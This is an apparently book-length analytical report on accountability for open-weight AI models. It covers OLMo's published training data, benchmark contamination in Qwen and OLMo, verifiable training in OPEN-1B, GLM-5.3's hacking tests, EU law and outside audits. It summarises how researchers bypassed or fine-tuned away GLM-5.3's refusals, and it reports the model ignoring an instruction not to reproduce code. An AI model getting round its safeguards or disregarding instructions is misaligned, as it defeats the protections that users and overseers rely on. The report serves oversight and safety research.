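The AuditBench researchers knew what was hidden in each model because they had trained it themselves. People who download a commercial model must infer what the developer did from the weights alone, which provide little evidence on some questions.

| Question | What outsiders can learn from the weights | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
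| What data did the developer use, and with what right? | Which passages the model can recite | The data, with its licences and permissions |
| Did the data include test questions? | Which questions the model seems to have memorised | A search of the data |
| Which behaviours did the developer train in on purpose? | That a behaviour exists | The fine-tuning data, training code and instructions to staff |
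| What did the developer know before release? | Almost nothing | Internal test results and correspondence |

People who sue AI developers over training data need to prove that a model was trained on their work. Some experts suggest using membership inference, a statistical test of whether a text was in a model's training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that such a test is not proof, because nobody can establish how often it gives false alarms. That would require versions of the model trained without the text, and training even one is too expensive. They accept stronger evidence, such as a model reproducing the text, but that doesn't show whether the developer had permission to use it.

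A developer's intentions are also hard to infer, as the auditors of DeepSeek's censored models found. They could check their results for Tulu 3 against its safety training data because its developer, Ai2, had published the data.

### What Ai2 publishes

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, also makes the OLMo models. It publishes their weights, training data, code, test results and documentation, along with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training.

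Ai2 also provides tools for searching the data. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes one that highlights passages in a model's answer that match its training text and shows the documents they appear in. For OLMo 2 32B, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. A match shows where the model could have learned a phrase, but doesn't prove that it learned it there.

Researchers can use the checkpoints to find out when a model acquired a trait. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports the scores of OLMo 2 1B checkpoints on CrowS-Pairs, a test of how often a model prefers the more stereotyped of two sentences. The score rose from 43% at step 300 to 55% at step 10,000, then only to 59% by step 66,200. Someone with only the final weights could measure the final score but could not discover that most of the rise came early.

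### Whether outside studies needed the training data

Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists several outside studies that used OLMo and claims that a fully open model "was essential" in all of them. The studies support this for some of their findings but not others.

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) had OLMo-7B-Instruct write 1,000 short case descriptions for each of two diseases. The model made the patient female in 98% of the sarcoidosis cases and 94% of the multiple sclerosis cases, whereas women make up about 64% and 76% of Americans with these diseases. The researchers then recorded the model's activations for the word "Male" in the sentence "The patient is Male" and inserted them while the model was processing the name of the disease. When they doubled the strength of these activations in one middle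 layer, the model made every patient male.

They used the same technique on 1,000 hospital notes about women with anxiety, after removing references to gender. The model predicted a risk of depression more often when they inserted "female" than "male", by 3.5 percentage points, and more often for "Black" than "white", by 8.3 points. The gaps varied a lot with the wording of the question. Simply stating the gender gave a gap of 3.6 points, and stating the race gave 4.3, so a black-box test would have found bias in the same direction.

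Ahsan and colleagues chose OLMo because they could not inspect GPT-4's internals. They used OLMo's weights and activations but not its training data, so an open-weight model such as Llama would probably have worked just as well.

Ai2 also mentions a study of knowledge cutoffs, the dates after which models are supposed to know nothing. This appears to be *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), which estimated models' real cutoffs by testing them on successive versions of the same documents. The estimates often differed drastically from the dates developers reported. The researchers didn't need the models' training data to find this mismatch, but they used published training datasets to explain it.

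The study of drug names divides in a similar way. Many drug names have a standard ending that indicates the type of drug, such as "-cillin" for some antibiotics. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, gave ten models invented names such as "dimicillin", and found that the models often treated them as real drugs of the matching type. They then measured how much a model relies on the ending of a real name. For ampicillin, the calculation is

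ending score = (*p*(dimicillin) − *p*(dimiglimto)) / (*p*(ampicillin) − *p*(dimiglimto))

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct definition, and "dimiglimto" is a nonsense word. If the probabilities were 90% for ampicillin, 70% for dimicillin and 20% for dimiglimto, the score would be 0.71, meaning that the ending alone accounts for most of what the model seems to know. The researchers averaged the score over ten sets of invented names for each drug.

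In a multiple-choice test on 653 real drugs, OLMo 3 7B relied mainly on the name's ending for 120 and on the whole name for 115. For 384, it did not reliably distinguish the real name from nonsense. Asked about 70 of the drugs it identified by their endings, it chose the correct definition 56 times but mentioned the ending when explaining only three of those answers.

Mo and colleagues found the shortcut in Qwen too, using only its weights. With OLMo, they could also count how often each drug appeared in the training text. The model relied more on the endings of drugs that appeared less often, though the correlation was weak (−0.21). This suggests that the model uses endings when its training text contained little about a drug, an explanation they could not have tested on Qwen.

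### Test questions in Qwen's training data

If a model was trained on the questions in a test, its score partly measures memory, a problem researchers call contamination. Contamination can make a score misleading even when the developer tested the right model. The problem with Llama 4 was different, because Meta advertised it using another version's ranking.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for contamination in Qwen2.5, whose training data Alibaba has not published. They gave models the first 60% of each question in several maths tests and let them continue. The table shows how often each model completed the questions word for word.

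| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Skill at maths does not enable a model to guess the exact wording of a question. Qwen also managed this only on the older tests. In the AIME, an American competition, it could complete the wording of six of the 30 questions from 2024 but none from 2025.

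Wu and colleagues also tested a finding by other researchers that reinforcement learning raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, which should have taught it nothing about maths. They reproduced the result, then repeated the experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards produced steady improvement. They concluded that the random rewards had only helped Qwen retrieve answers it had memorised.

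*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced the retrieval to layers 18 to 20 of the model. Adjusting particular neurons strengthened or weakened it. The study, whose authors include Alibaba staff, found no comparable memorisation in Llama 3.1 or OLMo 2.

The case for contamination is strong for MATH-500, and it depended on open weights, because an ordinary customer of a closed model could not have retrained the model or examined its layers. But Wu and colleagues are inconsistent about how certain they are, writing in one place that their results "confirm" contamination and in another that the tests "may suffer" from it. The evidence on another test, MinervaMath, is conflicting. Yan and colleagues used it as an example of contamination because Qwen's score rose sharply after training with meaningless rewards, but in Wu and colleagues' completion test, Qwen reproduced only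 one of MinervaMath's 272 questions.

A search of Qwen's training data could resolve this, and could also show how many copies of each question the data contained, whether they came with solutions, and at what stage of training they were used. It would not show whether Alibaba had included them on purpose. Wu and colleagues suspect that they came from ordinary web pages, where people post test questions alongside the answers.

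### Test questions in OLMo's training data

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) did run such a search on OLMo 3 in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They found that at least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark on which Ai2 reports the model's results, appeared word for word in the model's reinforcement learning data. Ai2 has since fixed the error.

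The researchers mainly looked for rewritten versions of test questions, which completion tests are likely to miss. They searched all the data Ai2 used after pretraining and a random 1% of the pretraining data. A program picked out the passages closest in meaning to each test question, and a language model judged whether they posed the same problem. Every question in MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks, had at least one equivalent, as did 76% of the harder programming problems in CodeForces. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of these equivalents.

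To find out how much this inflates scores, they fine-tuned models on 10,000 examples, including 500 rewritten questions from one half of a reasoning test called MuSR, and then tested them on the other half. OLMo 3 7B scored 11.4 percentage points higher than a copy fine-tuned without the rewritten questions, partly because that copy got worse during training. Two Qwen models gained 9.9 and 11.4 points. The researchers used four rewritten versions of each question, the rate they had estimated from MBPP, but this meant that 5% of the examples imitated a single test, so the effect in ordinary training could be smaller.

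Ai2 had published a score that was based partly on questions the model had already seen, and outsiders could prove this because Ai2 had also published the data. Spiesberger and colleagues thank the OLMo team for responding "with grace to criticism". The published data did not show whether anyone at Ai2 had noticed the problem before release.

Spiesberger and colleagues also warn against concluding that OLMo is unusually contaminated, since outsiders cannot search most developers' data. That conclusion would punish Ai2 for its transparency. This is a real problem for the case for openness, because Ai2 faced a precise accusation about ZebraLogic after publishing everything needed to make one, while a developer that withholds its data can dispute almost any estimate.

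*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a set of reinforcement learning problems that Ai2 checked against the model's earlier training data to help other researchers measure the effect of rewards without contamination.

### How OPEN-1B makes a training run checkable

A developer could publish one dataset and train on another. Repeating the training and comparing the weights doesn't normally work as a check, because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result depends on the order of the additions.

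An auditor who retrains a model and gets different weights can't tell whether the cause is rounding or undisclosed data. Rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. If a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it rounds to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. Over a whole training run, the tiny rounding differences lead to different weights.

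In September 2026, the company Gensyn released a small model designed to avoid this. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes software that adds numbers in the same order on every kind of chip. One published starting number determines the order of the training text and every random choice. At each of the 80,957 training steps, the software also calculated a hash, a short code that changes if that step's data, weights or gradients change. Gensyn published the pretraining data, the training code and a checkpoint every 100 steps.

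An auditor can replay one training step on her own computer, doing in sequence what 48 processors did in parallel. If she gets the published hash, the declared data and method produced that step. No individual could feasibly replay the whole run on one machine, so the plan is for many volunteers to check different steps.

If a developer secretly altered one training step, every later step would still follow correctly from the altered weights, so only someone who replayed that step would notice. Volunteers choosing steps at random would have to check 95% of the run, or about 76,900 steps, for a 95% chance of catching it. If the developer had altered 100 steps, about 2,400 checks would give the same chance. Donaghy and colleagues do not report how many steps outsiders have checked so far.

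OPEN-1B has 1.6 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens, which took 29.5 days on 48 Nvidia H100 chips. The method was about five times slower than ordinary training, a slowdown that would be hard to accept for a leading model. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a group of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, which had trained on ten times as much text.

A complete audit would prove that the published data and method produced the published weights. That would rule out secret training data, including the few examples that can be enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). It would not prove that the model is unbiased or safe. Donaghy and colleagues go too far when they write that an auditor could be "absolutely certain which biases may be present", because nobody can predict everything a model will learn from the dataset's 332 million documents.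 The audit also covers only pretraining, so it would not apply to fine-tuning that turned OPEN-1B into a chatbot. Auditors also rely on a software library that Gensyn itself calls proprietary.

### Whether a description of the data is enough

Two organisations that favour openness have argued that publishing weights alone is not enough. In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James writes that people with only the weights cannot fully study or modify a model. She gives the example of researchers who added new facts to OLMo's training data and watched the model memorise and forget them. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), the computer scientist James Landay calls publishing only the weights "open distribution". He argues that researchers without the training data cannot study how it shapes a model's cultural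 assumptions.

But both organisations would accept a detailed account of the data instead of the data itself. That account is still the developer's own description, which outsiders can't search for test questions or use to replay a training step. Stanford HAI requires the account to be auditable, but this helps only if an independent auditor can see the data. Few releases meet even this weaker standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about data that the Open Source Initiative requires.

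### Reasons to withhold the data

Copyright is one reason to accept a description of training data instead of the data itself. A developer that publishes its training data may be republishing other people's work without permission. It also becomes easier to sue, since an author who would struggle to prove that Qwen was trained on her book could find it in OLMo's data with a simple search. Openly licensed data may not avoid the problem either. Two-thirds of OPEN-1B's training mix is web pages, and a licence for a collection of pages does not mean that everyone who wrote them agreed to it.

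Training text can also contain personal information, which a developer cannot take back once others have copied it. Restricted access is a possible compromise. Ahsan and colleagues, for example, used hospital notes from a collection with names removed, which researchers can use only under a special licence. A developer could let approved auditors search its data on similar terms, though the public would then have to trust the auditors.

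The computing required limits what outsiders can do with published data. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), generating synthetic training data for OLMo 3 took about 4.9 million hours of processor time, more than 140 times as much as the whole OPEN-1B run, though on different chips. Few universities could repeat that. Searching the data takes much less computing, but Spiesberger and colleagues still lacked the resources to search more than 1% of the pretraining text.

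Fully open models are also much smaller than the leading ones. OLMo 3's largest version has 32 billion weights, while Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model that prompted the July letter, has 2.8 trillion according to Stanford HAI. So outsiders know most about the training of models that few businesses would choose for demanding work. Mozilla cites an estimate that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, but gives no figure for fully open models.

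Research on OLMo can still suggest what to look for in larger models. The drug-name shortcut and the inflated MuSR scores both appeared in Qwen models too. But finding ZebraLogic puzzles in OLMo's data is not evidence that they are in Kimi K3's or Claude's. Somebody outside those companies would need to search their data to establish whether the puzzles are there.

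## GLM-5.3: who answers for a model after its weights are released

Outsiders can answer some questions about a model without its training data. For example, they can test whether it can break into computers by building a practice network and telling the model to attack it. In 2026, several organisations ran hacking tests on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI. They broadly agreed that it was the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far. But by the time they published their results, anyone could download the model, and Z.ai could not get the copies back.

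### Z.ai's staged release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published the weights two weeks later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company made the model solely by fine-tuning its previous one, GLM-5.2, and held back the weights for safety testing because the new model was better than GLM-5.2 at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that at first only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments.

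Z.ai also published results from hacking tests. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, only those two of the models Z.ai tested did better than GLM-5.3.

Z.ai had been less forthcoming about GLM-5.2 in June. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted that the company had reported no results on hacking benchmarks, and ran its own tests. Gabriel Wagner of the consultancy Concordia AI told the journalists Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as its public reason for delaying a release of weights.

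Z.ai said it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor GLM-5.3's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring depend on controlling the service, so someone who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals.

### Anthropic's report

On September 29, Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders in April because of its hacking ability. It concludes that GLM-5.3 has similarly strong abilities and that Z.ai released it "without meaningful safeguards".

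*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. If every attempt had the same chance of success, two equally able models would differ by at least that much over half the time. On a second test, with 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of tasks, Mythos Preview in 6% and GLM-5.2 in none. One researcher also set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

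The comparison of safeguards is less even. Fasano and colleagues used three simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time, and none of them worked on safeguarded Claude models. But Vonk points out that two of the techniques require more control over the model than Anthropic allows its customers, so customers cannot use them on Claude. Only the third, which worked on GLM-5.3 64% of the time, compares how the models respond to the same treatment. The other two results mostly reflect the control a developer gives up by releasing the weights.

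Anthropic sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3 and gains if customers come to think of open weights as dangerous. Vonk, who usually argues for running models locally, thinks Anthropic's warning may be both sincere and convenient. Other laboratories can check Anthropic's claims about GLM-5.3 by downloading the model and repeating the tests. They need Anthropic's permission to do the same with Mythos Preview, so that half of the comparison is harder to check.

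The security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular had told it not to. Japan's AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

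Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Irregular's findings, and neither AsiaOne nor Vonk quotes any reply from the company to Anthropic. Z.ai chose to explain its precautions at launch, but nobody who tested the model afterwards could make the company explain why those precautions had proved so weak.

### Tests by bodies that do not sell models

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, twelve days before Anthropic published its own. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model to date for cyber tasks, but put it about four months behind the best American systems. Vonk gives GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench as 61.1%, against 100% for the best American result. This is much higher than the 12% Anthropic reported because CAISI counted the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial success.

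CAISI's and Anthropic's conclusions are consistent, though CAISI's sounds milder. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so a model that had almost caught up with Mythos Preview would be about four months behind. Anthropic stressed that GLM-5.3 was close to a model it had considered too dangerous for general release, while CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with newer models.

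The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes giving models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. The models also had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. For GLM-5.3, the research group Epoch AI made its own estimate, which Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

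| Open-weight model | Who estimated the gap | How far behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It treats the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. By Anthropic's count, selected defenders using Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The open models were also cheaper. A long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with the older Claude models AISI used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

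In July, the two governments' institutes jointly tested Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 steps on the simulated network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It didn't achieve the most serious kind of attack on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best models did so on an average of 20. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes caution that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

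They published these results on July 23, a few days before Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot AI, was due to release the weights. So they did not need public weights to test the model, though the way Moonshot hosted it limited which tests they could run. They also tested the closed American models with the providers' safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. A government institute can therefore get much of what it needs to measure dangerous abilities from a closed provider. Open weights mainly give that opportunity to everyone else, including Anthropic's researchers and Z.ai's other critics.

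### What Z.ai can no longer do

When a US export control directive applied to Claude Fable 5 in June, Anthropic switched the model off for every customer. Z.ai could not do that with GLM-5.3, because copies on other people's machines would keep working even if it closed accounts on its own service and took down its own download page. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous abilities.

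Z.ai also cannot see what those copies are doing. A closed provider can look for suspicious patterns in its traffic, ban the customers responsible and tighten safeguards that have been bypassed. The developer of an open-weight model learns about misuse only if a victim, an investigator or the attacker reveals it. This weakens the most basic part of accountability, because a developer cannot explain uses of its model that it doesn't know about.

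Z.ai also cannot make the refusals permanent. Researchers can remove trained safeguards from downloaded models, and Vonk reports that Anthropic did so with GLM-5.3 for about $4,400 in computing. The altered model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Other people put modified versions online within days of the release. Some developers are trying to build models that resist such tampering, but a recent preprint found that no current approach withstands every attack, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article on the dispute.

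How much harm has followed is uncertain. Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher who criticised the limits on Fable, argued on October 6 that, more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. His argument is a fair reply to anyone who predicted immediate disaster, but a lack of known attacks is weaker evidence of safety for an open model than for a closed one. Attackers rarely announce which model they used, and an investigator can't ask Z.ai for logs of a model running on somebody else's computer.

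The same lack of control also helps defenders. MIT Technology Review gives the example of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. In July, it used an open model to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents because its questions about the attack set off closed models' security filters. A provider's power to block attackers also lets it block victims, who may not have time to dispute the decision.

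### Developer, host, modifier and user

Suppose someone removes GLM-5.3's refusals and uploads the modified model to a website, and a criminal then runs it on rented computers to break into a hospital's network. If the model were closed, the hospital's lawyers would have an obvious company to question about its safeguards and logs. With GLM-5.3, they would have to consider the developer, the person who modified the model, the website that hosted it, and the company that rented out the computers, each of which controlled only part of what happened.

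Z.ai chose to release GLM-5.3 knowing how well it could hack. It can truthfully say that it trained the model to refuse and that somebody else undid that training. That would be a poor excuse if Z.ai knew beforehand how easily people could undo it, but we can't tell from the weights whether it did.

The host may be a website that stores the model's weights or a cloud company that runs the model. A website can delete a modified copy, though anyone who has already downloaded it can upload it elsewhere. A cloud company that offers the model as a service can screen requests and ban customers, much as the provider of a closed model does. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre equipment, so many of its users will depend on such companies. But if a criminal rents bare machines and installs the model himself, the company may know who is paying but not what he is running.

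Vonk describes whoever modifies a released model as "a third party answerable to no one". That is true of an anonymous uploader in practice, though not always in law. A company that sells a modified model can be identified and has to answer to its customers, which is why Perplexity had to fix its version of DeepSeek-R1 after researchers found that the censorship had returned.

The user who commits the crime is the easiest party to blame, but often the hardest to find. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access controls, logging, monitoring and security testing among the new duties of legitimate organisations that run the model themselves. A bank may handle these well, but a small firm that chose an open model because it was cheap may not handle them at all.

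A licence can't do much to hold these four together. The permissive MIT licence, which many open-weight developers use, lets people do almost anything with a model as long as they keep the copyright notice, and it disclaims the developer's liability. A stricter licence can forbid hacking, but the threat of a lawsuit for breach of contract won't deter a criminal who is willing to hack a hospital. The developer would also have to notice the breach, identify the person and sue, possibly in another country. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, because an automated process produces them. If it doesn't, the licence works only as a contract, and someone who got the file from a third party may never have agreed to it.

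Product liability law may do more to hold developers responsible. Under a new EU directive, which applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, software counts as a product, and injured people can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it can count as the manufacturer. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Courts will have to decide whether a company that gives away weights to win customers for its paid service is acting commercially, and whether a model is defective because other people can remove its safeguards.

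### The EU's partial exemption for open models

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest attempt to define in advance what an open-weight developer is responsible for. It applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Developers must normally document how they trained and tested the model and give the authorities that documentation on request. They must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

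Developers of open models can skip some of these duties if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and how to use it. They can keep the training data and training code private. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude models whose developers charge for them, forbid commercial use or require very large companies to get permission. The limit of 700 million users in Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 would therefore disqualify that model. Developers may still include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

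| Duty | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, for foreign developers | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, securing the model | No | Yes |

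The exemption does not apply if the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning it is capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

The threshold is a poor guide to hacking ability. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 only by fine-tuning, which usually takes far less computing than the original training. Yet the model went from no successes to four on Anthropic's second test. A model could therefore become dangerous without getting much closer to the legal threshold, and the Commission would have to notice this and designate it.

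The rules for modifiers have a similar gap. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Anthropic spent about 2,200 hours of chip time removing GLM-5.3's refusals. At 10¹⁵ calculations a second, roughly what a modern AI chip can do at full speed, that comes to

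2,200 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 8 × 10²¹ calculations.

For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or some 400 times more. A person could remove every refusal from such a model and stay far below the threshold for these duties.

The Commission gained its main enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, twelve days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers bring the Commission close to a forum in Bovens's full sense, but an order to recall GLM-5.3 would not reach the copies that people had already downloaded.

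### Whether openness deserves special treatment

The lawyer David Atkinson argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025) that open developers should meet the same legal and ethical standards as everyone else. In his view, they invoke "democratization" and "innovation" to win exemptions without showing that their models deliver either, and open models have not ended the dominance of the largest companies. He would keep only a narrow safe harbour for non-commercial scientific research that meets certain conditions.

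One argument for an exemption is that the cost of preparing files for regulators and hiring a representative in Brussels may lead a university group not to publish at all. Supporters also cite the wider benefits of open models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Outsiders can also supply some of the missing information, as CAISI did when it measured GLM-5.2's hacking ability, which Z.ai had left out of its results.

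That last argument does not extend to how a developer trained and tested its model, and open developers can skip the documentation that would describe this. EU lawmakers kept the copyright policy and the training summary compulsory because publishing a model does not necessarily reveal what went into it. Nor does it necessarily reveal how the developer tested the model for safety, but for an open model without systemic risk, the authorities have no routine right to that documentation, and the developer may have no representative in the EU whom they could ask for it.

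Many experts favour a staged release, according to MIT Technology Review. The developer would start with a closed model and widen access as evidence of its safety accumulated, so it would face questions before releasing the weights. Z.ai did a brief version of this, but it set the two-week period and judged the results itself. An outside examiner with the power to extend the delay would have had some leverage over Z.ai in August, but much less by September.

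Atkinson's safe harbour would probably cover much of the work of a non-profit such as Ai2, but not a commercial release like GLM-5.3. Ai2 would lose little without the safe harbour, since it already publishes most of what the authorities would want to see. The EU's exemption saves the most work for developers that publish very little beyond their weights.

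## Outside audits and disclosure law: checking closed developers without releasing weights

Researchers who tested GLM-5.3 after its release could do what they liked with the model, but they could not read Z.ai's records or question its staff. A closed provider can give outsiders that same access to its model, as well as access to its records and staff, without publishing anything, which supporters of open weights often overlook.

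### How auditors can study weights they cannot take away

The simplest method is a restricted interface. The auditor sends instructions to the company's servers, which record the model's activations, calculate gradients or fine-tune a copy, and then return the results. This lets the auditor run many white-box tests without receiving the weights.

An interface that returns too much detail about a model's activations would reveal its weights. Suppose one layer of a model multiplies a list of *n* input numbers, x, by a table of weights, W, to produce y = Wx. Anyone who sees *n* independent pairs of x and y can calculate W with ordinary algebra. Each token supplies one pair, so for a layer with 8,000 inputs, the activations from a single long document might be enough. The company can reduce this risk by running the analysis itself and returning only a summary, such as how accurately a classifier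 distinguished two kinds of user. Or the auditors can write their tests on a mock model, which they can examine freely, and have the company run them on the real one.

Auditors who need more freedom can work in a secure room at the company's offices, on computers that stay there. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites, where operators also have secrets to protect. Companies negotiating a merger use "clean teams", who may read the other side's confidential papers but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. An audit firm could likewise keep staff who had studied one developer's models off work for that developer's competitors. Confidentiality agreements would make auditors liable for leaks. The remaining risk of leaks may be no greater than the risk developers already take with their own employees, whom rivals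 regularly try to hire.

The auditor needs protection too, because a company that sees the test questions can train its model on them. A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer chip, can in principle keep the weights hidden from the auditor and the questions hidden from the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues report in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software for this, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

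### What a full audit would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes regular outside audits of the leading developers and deals mainly with closed models. Its contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and could gain work if developers adopted the plan.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They list four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and harm from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence.

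The auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can still give a false impression of its developer. The company may be running a riskier experimental model internally, or it may loosen a filter on its public service the day after the audit ends. So auditors would also look at how the company makes decisions and uses its computing hardware. Records of chip use could reveal a large training run that nobody had mentioned.

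Deeper audits cost more, so the proposal has four levels of assurance. The costs in the table are rough estimates, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Length and cost | Main access | What the audit could still miss | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safeguards on or off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already |
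| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial view of the model's internals; samples of training logs; staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Weights and activations of all models; authority to examine anything | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
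| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced visits | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

At the first level, the auditor accepts much of what the company says without checking it. At the second level, she repeats some of the company's tests, checks that the model she examined is the one customers receive, and can switch off the safeguards. With that access to Claude Fable 5, an auditor could have compared its answers with and without the hidden limits. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for every developer within about a year of the state of the art, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest governments might one day need the fourth level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

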